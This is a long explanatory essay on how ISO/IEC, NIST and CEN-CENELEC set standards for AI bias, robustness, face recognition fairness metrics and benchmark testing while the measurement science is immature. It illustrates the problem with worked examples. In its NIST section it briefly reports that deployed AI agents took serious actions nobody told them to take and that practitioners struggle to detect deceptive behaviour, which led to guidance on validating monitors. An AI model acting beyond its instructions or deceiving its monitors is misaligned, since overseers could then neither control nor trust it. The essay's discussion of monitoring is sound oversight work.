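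The same paragraph recommends two methods that don't depend on a particular dataset. In one, testers change only the demographic information in a prompt and track how the output changes. In the other, they give the model a prompt with almost no context, such as "leader", and look at what it produces. These methods are likely to stay useful longer than a named benchmark, because testers can write new prompts when models improve or when the old ones leak into training data. The three benchmarks are only examples, but a cautious company will probably run the ones listed.

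### Robustness and language models

SC 42 has gone further with robustness, which is roughly whether a system's output holds up when its input changes a little. Its series on neural network robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, also began with a technical report in 2021. By 2023, part 2, on methods that use mathematical proof (formal methods), was a full International Standard. Part 3, on statistical methods, was a draft International Standard in early 2026, and its ballot was due to close on 27 April, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

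Alder could use either approach to check that a trivial change in an applicant's stated income doesn't reverse a decision. With a formal method, it would try to prove that no change of up to €100 reverses the decision. With a statistical one, it might try 10,000 random changes within that range. If none reversed the decision, Alder could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such changes would.

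Robustness probably reached a full standard sooner partly because people who disagree about justice can still agree on whether a proof is correct or a sample is large enough. But somebody still has to decide that €100 is the right size of change and that 3 in 10,000 is rare enough.

One way to make a bias standard more specific is to write it for a narrower field. In February 2026, SC 42's members were voting on whether to start a technical specification, TS 26312, on bias in AI used by healthcare organisations. It would focus on models that are less accurate for some demographic groups or that may unfairly disadvantage them. A committee writing only for healthcare may find it easier to say which errors matter most than one also writing for lenders and employers.

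The committee's new project on large language models, ISO/IEC 26200, is much broader. ETUC reported in the same month that members had approved it. The plan covers test methods, performance criteria, bias mitigation, risk management and security, for uses including healthcare, finance, education and public services. The committee addressed fairness in a technical report and a technical specification, but it is developing this project directly as a full standard, in a field where tests of the same property often give conflicting results.

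Under the 36-month rule, the project has until about early 2029 to reach its approval stage, or a year longer with an extension. If its members can't resolve the technical problems in time, the Directives allow them to publish a technical specification while they keep working towards a standard.

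## What does NIST do when the measurement science is not ready?

Unlike SC 42, NIST has no member countries to satisfy, so it can publish research and voluntary guidance for years without writing requirements. Face recognition is the best example. NIST published error rates for different groups of people in 2019, and nearly five years later an ISO/IEC committee published a full standard on how to measure differences between groups.

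### Bias, and risks that nobody can measure

In 2021 NIST asked the public to comment on a proposal for managing bias in AI. It published the revised version in March 2022 as Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev et al., 2022). The publication offers preliminary guidance, not a standard.

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish statistical, systemic and human bias. In the hospital example, the AI tool might have been trained on too few patients in group B, which is a statistical bias. If people in group B live far from any specialist, the bias is systemic, because it comes from how institutions work. Human bias enters if doctors follow the tool's advice without looking at the patient. A confusion matrix can show the effect of the small sample, but not how far patients live from a specialist or what doctors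 do with a referral. They concluded that a purely statistical view of bias leaves out part of "the full spectrum of risks". So even if everyone had agreed on a fairness metric, NIST would have had a reason not to base its guidance on one.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, groups an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", the organisation chooses metrics for the most significant risks it has found, and documents the risks that it cannot or will not measure.

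Alder, the lender from the discussion of ISO's specification, has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity. If it followed the framework, it would document that it can't measure whether its system treats ethnic groups differently. This takes almost no effort, and it keeps readers from assuming there is no gap because none was reported. But the framework doesn't require Alder to start collecting the data, and it accepts the same kind of note for a risk that a company could measure but would rather not.

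NIST helps organisations find metrics through an online collection of measurement methods and tools, but it warns that listing a method or tool there is not an "endorsement, validation, or determination of suitability".

### Sorting topics by readiness

In July 2024 NIST published *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5), a plan for US work on international AI standards. It sorts topics into three tiers according to how much people need a standard, how urgent it is, how much international work would help, and how much science there is to build on.

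| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology, testing methods (including tests for bias), risk management, transparency about systems and data |
| Needed, but the science has to mature | Measuring energy use, shared test datasets, procedures for checking compliance |
| Needed, but the foundations are missing | Explainability and interpretability, how people and AI systems should work together |

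Bias testing is in the top tier, even though bias benchmarks often rank models differently, because a topic qualifies if at least one part of it is ready. NIST had good testing practice in mind, such as showing that a test measures what it is named for. It put agreed test datasets in the middle tier, because people first have to agree on what to test and how.

NIST puts explainability in the bottom tier. Researchers have proposed many techniques for showing how an AI system reached a decision, but NIST says they have yet to establish which techniques are useful for which purposes. The same gap applies to reasoning models, which were not yet common in July 2024. A chain of thought looks like an explanation, but researchers still have to show what people can safely use it for.

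NIST also asks whether testing and transparency might bring benefits similar to those of explanations. Sometimes they would. The employer who swapped the order of Reed's and Marsh's applications found the model's bias without trusting anything the model had written. But the employer ran that test because they already suspected that order mattered, and nobody can test for every fault.

The plan warns that standards written before the science is ready may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Where metrics are missing, NIST recommends frameworks that set out a process, like its own.

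The tiers are rough judgements because NIST applied its criteria qualitatively. NIST says the field still needs a rigorous way to decide when a topic is ready. The April 2025 edition of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) made only minor editorial updates.

### Error rates for faces

A face recognition algorithm compares two photos and gives them a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, it declares a match. It can make two kinds of mistake. In a false match, it accepts photos of two different people as the same person, which could let a stranger unlock your phone. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise that two photos show the same person, which could lock you out.

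In December 2019, NIST published Interagency Report 8280, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which reported how often these errors happened for people of different ages, sexes, and races or countries of birth. According to NIST's announcement, the study tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photos. Most of the algorithms worked better for some groups than for others, but NIST said that how well they work for each group depends on the algorithm, the application and the data (quoted in infoDOCKET, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, 2019).

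NIST published the error rates for each group without turning them into a fairness score. This was probably the most useful decision in this history, because it let other people try out scores that were developed later.

In 2021, the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and scientists at NIST each proposed a fairness measure for face recognition. Idiap's was the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, and NIST's was the Inequity Rate. Howard, Laird and colleagues applied both to NIST's error rates in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022). They had to copy the error rates from an annex by hand because nobody had published them in machine-readable form.

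Vemury and Howard (2022) summarised the faults in both scores in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*. The Swiss score adds up the differences between groups in the two error rates, but false matches are usually far rarer than false non-matches. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 10 in 100,000 for another, while the false non-match rates are 1% and 2%. The differences are 0.00009 and 0.01. With equal weights, the tenfold gap in false matches adds less than a hundredth as much to the score as the twofold gap in false non-matches.

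NIST's score uses ratios, so it doesn't have that problem. But it divides the highest rate by the lowest, so the result is undefined if the lowest is zero, which happens easily in practice. If a group's true false match rate is 1 in 100,000 and the tester makes 100,000 comparisons, the tester has a 37% chance of seeing no false matches.

Howard and his colleagues proposed a third score, based on the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality. In July 2022 NIST compared the proposed scores in a draft report released for comment, Interagency Report 8429. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST considered none of them ideal and leaned towards a score that compares the worst-off group with a typical group.

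### Two measures, two winners

The measure NIST leaned towards divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For four groups, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of their rates. If every group has the same rate, the measure equals 1.

The Gini coefficient is the average difference in error rate across every pair of groups, divided by twice the average error rate. It is 0 when every group has the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors.

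Here are the false matches per 100,000 comparisons for two invented algorithms, P and Q.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Group 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Highest rate ÷ geometric mean | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.40 |

For P, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 48 (2 × 2 × 2 × 6), or about 2.63, and 6/2.63 is about 2.28. For Q, it is the fourth root of 16, which is 2, and 4/2 is 2. So Q looks fairer by this measure.

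The Gini coefficient uses the differences between all six pairs of groups. In P, three pairs differ by 4 and three don't differ, so the average difference is 2. In Q, four pairs differ by 3 and two don't differ, so the average is also 2. This average is then divided by twice the average rate, which is 3 in P and 2.5 in Q. The result is 2/6 = 0.33 for P and 2/5 = 0.40 for Q, so P now looks fairer.

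Neither result is a mistake. Under P, one group has three times as many errors as everyone else, while under Q, half the people have four times as many errors as the other half. The geometric mean measure rates P worse because it measures how far the worst-off group is from the rest. The Gini coefficient rates Q worse because it counts every gap, and Q has more of them. Someone who worries most about one group being singled out should prefer Q, but we can't determine from NIST's data, excellent as it is, whether that should be the main worry.

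NIST now publishes a table that gives the best and worst rates for each kind of error, along with five summaries of the spread. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* still calls these summary measures drafts, but companies can choose which ones to advertise. In 2024 the developer Paravision emphasized the highest false match rate in any group, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*. That is a sensible priority, and Q would do better than P on that measure, with 4 to P's 6, but a buyer should still look at the whole row.

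A fairness score can also mislead if people read it alone. Vemury and Howard point out that an algorithm that declares every pair of photos a match is perfectly fair, because its false match rate is 100% for everyone. They suggest first removing every algorithm that some other algorithm beats on both accuracy and fairness. This left nine of the 127 algorithms in NIST's data. A buyer choosing among the nine still has to weigh accuracy against fairness. One from Intellifusion missed 0.38% of true matches and had an unfairness score of 0.37, while one from Didglobal missed only 0.22% but scored 0.54.

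### From error rates to a standard

The international work overlapped with NIST's. SC 37, the ISO and IEC committee for biometrics, registered a project in August 2020 and approved it in January 2021, before anyone had tested the competing scores. Its members then argued over the scores at length, submitting 47 comments on the first working draft and 101 on the third. The standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, came out in October 2024.

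ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024) is a full International Standard that sets requirements for how to run a test. Before testing, the tester must write a plan that names the groups, the measures and the size of difference that matters. When a test covers sex, the tester must establish each person's sex from DNA or by asking them. Testers should not guess anyone's group from the photo the algorithm will process, because a distorted image could then affect both the guess and the match.

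For more than two groups, the standard gives methods for both measures that disagreed about P and Q. Vemury and Howard reported that by November 2022 the drafters had "deprecated" aggregate scores that combine several measures into one. The published version covers these scores in an annex that provides information but sets no requirements.

The standard doesn't set a maximum acceptable difference. It leaves that to regulators and buyers, who can set a limit using at least one of the listed methods. Their choice of method could matter as much as the limit. For example, Q would pass and P would fail if the worst rate could be at most 2.1 times the geometric mean, but P would pass and Q would fail if the Gini coefficient could be at most 0.35.

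SC 37 is already revising the document. The revision began on 20 January 2025, less than four months after publication, according to *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Waiting produced a method that testers can follow and a clear account of what the method leaves open, but not a final answer.

Waiting also meant that companies had to comply with fairness rules using whatever measure they could find. In November 2022 there was still no standard for measuring fairness in biometric systems, although, as Vemury and Howard noted, governments in the EU, the US, Australia and the UK had already adopted or proposed rules. Some of these prohibited discrimination, and others required companies to assess differences between groups.

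Face recognition was also unusually easy to test. NIST knew whether each pair of photos showed the same person, so it could count the errors. It had millions of photos, and the task was the same for every algorithm. Researchers who want to know whether a chain of thought reflects a model's real reasoning usually have no known correct answers to check against, so they might make less progress in five years.

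### NIST's AI work in 2025 and 2026

Since the face recognition standard came out, NIST's US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as helping industry develop voluntary standards, testing AI systems for national security risks under voluntary agreements, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments.

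In 2025, NIST began a pilot to speed up the slow early stage of standards work. It gathers comments and writes a "zero draft", a rough text that it offers to a standards body, which can change whatever it likes. NIST chose subjects such as documenting models and datasets, and testing AI systems. A zero draft gives a committee a text to start from, but if the science is missing, the committee will only reach the problem of how to measure the property sooner.

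Some of the missing science is statistical. NIST's early 2026 draft, AI 800-2, proposes voluntary practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes three stages: deciding what to measure and choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

NIST's *New Report*, a companion report published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 questions right and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75%, but because the 200 questions are a sample, its generalized accuracy could easily be anywhere from 69% to 81%. A second model that always scores 72% on the test has lower benchmark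 accuracy but may have equal or higher generalized accuracy. A standard that required "75% accuracy" would have to specify which kind it meant.

Averages can also hide differences in consistency. NIST tested 22 language models, and a group of them scored roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks. The models mostly got a given word problem about a small table right every time or wrong every time, but when asked whether an argument was logically valid, they were more likely to get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. That difference matters a great deal to a company that needs to rely on a single answer.

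The centre has been more cautious about monitoring AI systems once they are in use. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts. They found that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms were "nascent". Practitioners struggled, among other things, to identify deceptive behaviour, and they disagreed about how much monitoring to automate and how much to have people do. Rao and colleagues listed these problems for researchers to work on and did not turn them into requirements.

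Seven months later NIST published advice on a closely related subject anyway, because AI agents had taken serious actions that nobody had told them to take, and companies needed guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test such agents. One is to validate and secure the monitors that watch an agent. The agencies expect new technical solutions to "reshape the details of implementation". This is a reasonable way to give advice before the science is ready, because a company can check whether its monitor catches known misbehaviour even if nobody has agreed on a general measure of how good a monitor is.

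### Easy to revise and easy to ignore

Guidance of this kind is easy to correct. NIST can publish a new version without asking thirty countries to vote, and a company that was following the old one hasn't broken any law. Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large US companies, supports voluntary AI standards because they can change with the technology. Its members also have a self-interested reason to like them, since nobody can fine a company for ignoring a voluntary standard.

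Developers can skip monitor validation if they find it expensive, and those that do probably have the monitors that most need checking. Much of what NIST knows also depends on developers' cooperation, since they can decline its voluntary agreements. And because no law fixes what the guidance must contain, political changes can affect it. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

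NIST also can't stop a legislature or a large customer from making its guidance compulsory, even when it calls that guidance preliminary and voluntary. Some US state laws already refer to the AI Risk Management Framework, and many organisations wrote NIST's old advice on passwords into their rules. If a hospital's purchasing department requires suppliers to follow NIST's benchmark practices, the suppliers will treat the practices as a checklist, and the contract is unlikely to repeat NIST's caveats.

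Anyone who cites NIST's guidance in a rule also has to decide which edition to cite. If the rule names the 2026 edition, companies may have to keep following it after NIST corrects errors in it. If the rule names whichever edition is current, corrections take effect at once, but NIST can then change companies' legal duties by revising a document it wrote as advice.

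## What does CEN-CENELEC do when the law cannot wait for the measurement?

NIST can leave a gap in its guidance until the science improves. CEN and CENELEC have less freedom, because the AI Act already requires companies to deal with bias by a set date. Most of the standards they have finished so far need little measurement. The bias standard is still a draft, and the whole programme ran so late that EU lawmakers postponed the deadline.

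### From a law to a legal presumption

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only general "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. Article 10 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their data in ways that suit the system's purpose. They must look for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so Article 10 would apply to Alder, the lender from the discussion of ISO's documents. The article does not specify a metric for bias or a limit on it.

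The Commission asks the standards bodies to fill the gap. It sent its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and an amended one in 2025. The amended request covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but not its separate duties for general-purpose models. A European standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard.

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, then writes a draft. Seven European Commission officials have registered to follow its work, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The officials explain the law and warn of problems, but they have no vote and don't write any of the text.

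The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body and the national bodies vote. To pass, it needs support from enough countries, with enough combined weight by population. Normally, the committee then reviews the comments and puts a revised text to a second, formal vote.

Next, the Commission assesses the standard against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and providers who follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. A provider can ignore the standard,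 but then has to show in some other way that it complies.

The Commission does reject texts. It decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system because the standard's overall purpose and idea of risk differed too much from the Act's. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

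The checklist also makes it harder for JTC 21 to copy SC 42's solution to the fairness problem. As Davis and Schmidt point out, CEN and CENELEC have already adopted TS 12791, which lets each organisation choose its own fairness metric. But they adopted it as a technical specification, not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. If JTC 21 put the same clauses into a harmonised standard, a reviewer might accept that a lender's choice of metric isn't arbitrary, since the lender has to justify it in writing. But the reviewer would also want objectively verifiable tests of compliance with the law, and these would be difficult to provide when two lenders can both comply and each would fail the other's test.

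### What a mistake costs

Birch, Alder's competitor, can comply with TS 12791 even though it refuses 5% of older applicants who would repay and 30% of younger ones. While the specification is voluntary, Birch's compliance has little legal weight, and an investigating authority could apply the text of the Act directly. If a cited standard contained the same clauses, the authority would have to start by presuming that Birch had met the requirement, and then explain why it hadn't.

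Discrimination law would still apply to Birch, because the presumption covers only the AI Act, and the Act itself lets authorities step in when a compliant system still presents a risk. But vague wording would have shifted some of the burden of proof from Birch to the authority. The authority might not even check, since under the Act as adopted in 2024 most providers of high-risk systems, including lenders, assess their own compliance.

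A precise rule has a different weakness. Suppose the standard allowed refusal rates among good payers to differ by at most 5 percentage points between age groups. Two lenders each test their system on 80 older and 60 younger good payers, the same numbers as Alder.

| | True refusal rates, older / younger | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| A lender with no gap | 10% / 10% | about 70% |
| A lender with a real gap | 10% / 20% | about 20% |

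So nearly a third of the lenders with no gap would fail by chance, and about a fifth of those with a 10-point gap would pass. With 2,000 good payers in each group, both kinds of error would almost disappear, but a small lender may not have that many records. If the rule were voluntary guidance, a lender that failed by chance could publish an explanation and carry on. Under a cited standard, it would lose the presumption of conformity, and a lender that passed by chance would gain a legal defence for a real disparity.

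Removing a bad metric from a standard takes time. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard that the Commission has cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. A restriction could be useful for an immature metric, because the Commission could withhold the presumption of conformity from one faulty clause and leave the rest in force. But somebody has to notice the fault and make a case, and companies that have built their tests around the clause will have reasons to defend it. To substitute a better metric, JTC 21 would need a new edition, which the Commission would have to assess and cite.

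### The bias standard

The Commission's 2023 request asked for "procedures for detecting and addressing biases", including possible proxy discrimination, in which a system uses, for example, a postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. It also said that the standards should reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Davis and Schmidt argue that the state of the art for bias is "far from settled", so the committee had to write a standard before researchers had reached agreement.

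In January 2025 the Commission circulated a draft of its amended request. In it, according to Davis and Schmidt, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, and limited how they could borrow definitions from other standards. The Commission wanted to keep them from uncritically using ISO texts that might conflict with the Act. For example, SC 42's definition of bias is deliberately neutral, while the Act addresses bias that harms people.

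JTC 21 began its project on bias, the draft standard prEN 18283, on 5 November 2024. In early January 2026, experts spent three days in Delft reviewing it alongside a related draft on dataset quality. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the committee was still making adjustments in February and aimed to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June, so officials could review them before the public enquiry. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed the bias standard as under development.

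The German standards body DIN now sells an English version of the draft dated November 2026. If the committee met its June target, about five months passed between the draft going to the Commission and the date of that version. That would be normal for this programme. JTC 21 finished its risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The enquiry version, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May.

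Alder and Birch mainly need to know whether the bias standard fixes a metric or lets them choose one. The free abstract doesn't settle this. It lists "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias, but contains no metric or threshold, and "measures" could mean either measurements or countermeasures.

The standard described in CEN-CENELEC's abstract covers bias in data and bias from the design of the algorithm, including bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) don't want "according to their specification of the AI system". This suggests that the provider's own specification helps determine which bias counts as unwanted. Suppose Birch specified that younger and older defaulters must be equally likely to get a loan, and wrote nothing about good payers. Its 25-point gap among good payers might then not count as unwanted bias.

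The abstract adds that this applies "in the context of the AI Act". That wording may close the loophole, because Article 10 concerns bias that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not Birch objects to it. How well it does so depends on the clauses, and the enquiry is a good time for outsiders to check them.

The draft probably leaves the choice of metric at least partly to the provider. The Commission asked for procedures, and no single metric suits all the lenders, hospitals and employers the standard has to serve. If the draft does leave providers a choice, the committee will have to persuade the Commission that their choice isn't arbitrary.

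### Skipping a vote

By autumn 2025 most of the AI standards were late. In October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the wider working groups would then see for information and final comments. If a draft did well enough in its public enquiry, it could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

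This could save months, but the enquiry is when people outside the committee first try to apply a test to their own systems. Suppose a hospital commented that a required metric gives meaningless results for groups of fewer than 50 patients. The committee would normally have to respond before the formal vote, but under the exceptional procedure the comment could wait for the second edition, while the Commission cited the first and companies relied on it. A serious fault might persuade enough countries to vote no, and the Commission could still refuse to cite the standard. But a fault that only a few specialists understood could easily get past both the vote and the Commission.

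The quality management standard, prEN 18286, was the first test of the new procedure. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft failed, and ETUC reported that it had support from too few countries, that its population-weighted support was too low, and that it had attracted 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the committee set aside five days in London in March for people who wanted an answer reconsidered.

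Because the enquiry had failed, CEN-CENELEC couldn't use the shortcut. The revised text went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to CEN-CENELEC's record of the project, and it passed. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The process took almost a year from the start of the enquiry to the citation.

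The procedure arguably worked when the vote failed, because national bodies stopped a text they thought inadequate and the committee revised it. The vote also shows how much disagreement a standard can provoke even when it doesn't measure anything difficult. EN 18286 is meant to satisfy Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, so even if Alder followed it perfectly, it would not be presumed to have dealt with bias under Article 10.

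Luxembourg's July list includes five major publications that JTC 21 has finished. Three are technical reports, which set no requirements. The other two are EN 18286 and EN 18274, which covers the competence of professional AI ethicists. Both set requirements for people and organisations, not for the measured behaviour of an AI system.

JTC 21 can't fully solve the bias problem this way. A quality management standard can focus on the organisation because Article 17 requires a quality management system. For other requirements, the Commission's checklist directs the committee to focus on the product. Article 10 falls between the two because it requires data management practices, but those practices have to find and reduce bias in a particular system.

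### Moving the date

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to link their start to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A slow standards committee could then delay the duties, and companies that want to avoid them would have a reason to keep arguing about the standard.

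In 2026, EU lawmakers passed Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act to delay its duties for high-risk AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for uses on the Act's own list, such as lending and hiring, moved by 16 months to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they moved to August 2028. The duties themselves remain, including those on data governance.

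The bias standard could still miss the new date for lenders. If its enquiry opened at the end of November 2026 and lasted twelve weeks, as it did for the quality management standard, EN 18286, it would close in late February 2027. If the draft failed, and the committee took as long as it did with EN 18286 to repair the text and get it cited, the citation would come in the second half of November 2027. Alder would then have about two weeks to read the final standard, choose or adopt a metric, collect the data and run the tests. If the draft passed its enquiry and skipped the formal vote, Alder would have several more months, but it might be working from a text with known faults left to be fixed in the second edition.

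The law can apply without the standard. If there were none by December 2027, Alder could write its own case that it had examined its data for bias and taken suitable steps. It would have less legal certainty, and a small lender might have to pay for legal advice that a large one could get from its own staff. These drawbacks have to be weighed against those of a cited standard with a bad metric, which would give legal certainty to lenders that hadn't dealt with bias properly.

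### Who gets to decide?

Davis and Schmidt also object to the arrangement on grounds of legitimacy. In their view, the Act gives difficult questions about values to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Those bodies can answer the questions themselves, which they arguably have no mandate to do, or seek consensus among people with conflicting interests, which may be impossible when methods for finding and reducing bias are so unsettled.

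This is more convincing for some clauses than for others. Engineers and statisticians are the right people to decide how many loans a test needs, or how to keep test data separate from training data. They have no special authority on whether a lender should worry more about refusing people who would repay or about lending to people who can't.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, made a related complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards, and that the public should be able to see the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. It relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in a case about building materials. In 2024 it held that an overriding public interest justified giving people access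 to such standards.

The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It added that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also couldn't have published the experts' affiliations, because it didn't have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

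The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems, which have much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. That seems a good reason to let these companies take part, but it is a poor argument against publishing committee members' employers.

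On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. ETUC reports that 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, and cautions that they may not be representative. A count of experts doesn't show who has time to write the text. The EU funds some of the groups with fewer resources, giving the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but that money has to cover their work on all standards, not only AI.

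In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and said they had done much more than usual to inform people about the AI standards. For example, they have a dedicated website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules still restrict working documents to the bodies that take part.

The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews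 the substance of their standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness.

The Commission's review is a good safeguard against a standard that contradicts the Act, but a weaker one against a doubtful choice of fairness metric, because officials can only compare the standard with the law, and the law contains no metric. Alder's and Birch's ideas of fairness might both be consistent with Article 10. If JTC 21 chose Alder's, the minutes would be the best record of why, and outside researchers could use them to find mistakes before the standard took effect.

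### Could the Commission write the rule itself?

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fall back on common specifications, which are technical rules that it issues as legal acts. It can do so if the standards bodies refuse its request or miss the deadline, or if their standards don't comply with the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable time. Following a common specification creates the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard.

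This would answer part of the legitimacy objection, because a public institution would be making the choice. But common specifications remedy a missing document, and the Commission would face the same conflict between metrics as JTC 21, probably with less practical experience. A mistaken specification would also be harder for a provider to avoid, because a provider who departs from a common specification has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the specification used Alder's metric, Birch would have to prove that a different idea of fairness was "equivalent" to it, which makes little sense.

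In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it had no plans for common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance is the better choice when measurement is immature, because the Commission could describe several metrics, explain when each one misleads and correct the text as research improved, without giving anyone a presumption of conformity that later turned out to be undeserved.

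There is also pressure to change the system as a whole. The Commission has evaluated Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standard-setting. According to Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), a summary of the results, the regulation has been "moderately successful" in shortening the time it takes to develop harmonised standards. Faster procedures would help when the process delays experts who already know what to write, but they would do little for bias, where a committee could publish sooner only by accepting vaguer clauses or a metric with less evidence behind it.

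*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that EU law should not use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights, and that legislation should be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. Lawmakers, rather than engineers, would then have to decide whether Alder's or Birch's complaint counts for more, or at least say who should decide. If they wrote a metric into the Act, they would need another amendment to remove it.

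## What happened when immature metrics were written into rules anyway?

Two American metrics, one for hiring and one for passwords, fit fairly well with the prediction that rules keep flawed metrics in use. The international temperature scale does not fit, because its makers adopted it in 1927 knowing that it was only approximately right, and their successors have replaced it three times.

### The four-fifths rule

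In 1978 four US government agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which told employers how the agencies would judge hiring tests. One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law against discrimination at work. The agencies needed a quick way to decide which employers deserved a closer look, and they chose a ratio:

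impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If the ratio is below 0.8, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of "adverse impact", and the employer has to show that its selection procedure is valid, for example that it predicts how well people do the job.

Suppose a firm has five applicants from each of two groups and hires three from one and four from the other. The selection rates are 60% and 80%, so their ratio is 0.75 and the firm fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8. Hiring one more person from the first group would have raised the ratio to 1. A firm that gave all ten applicants the same 70% chance of a job would fail about 61% of the time.

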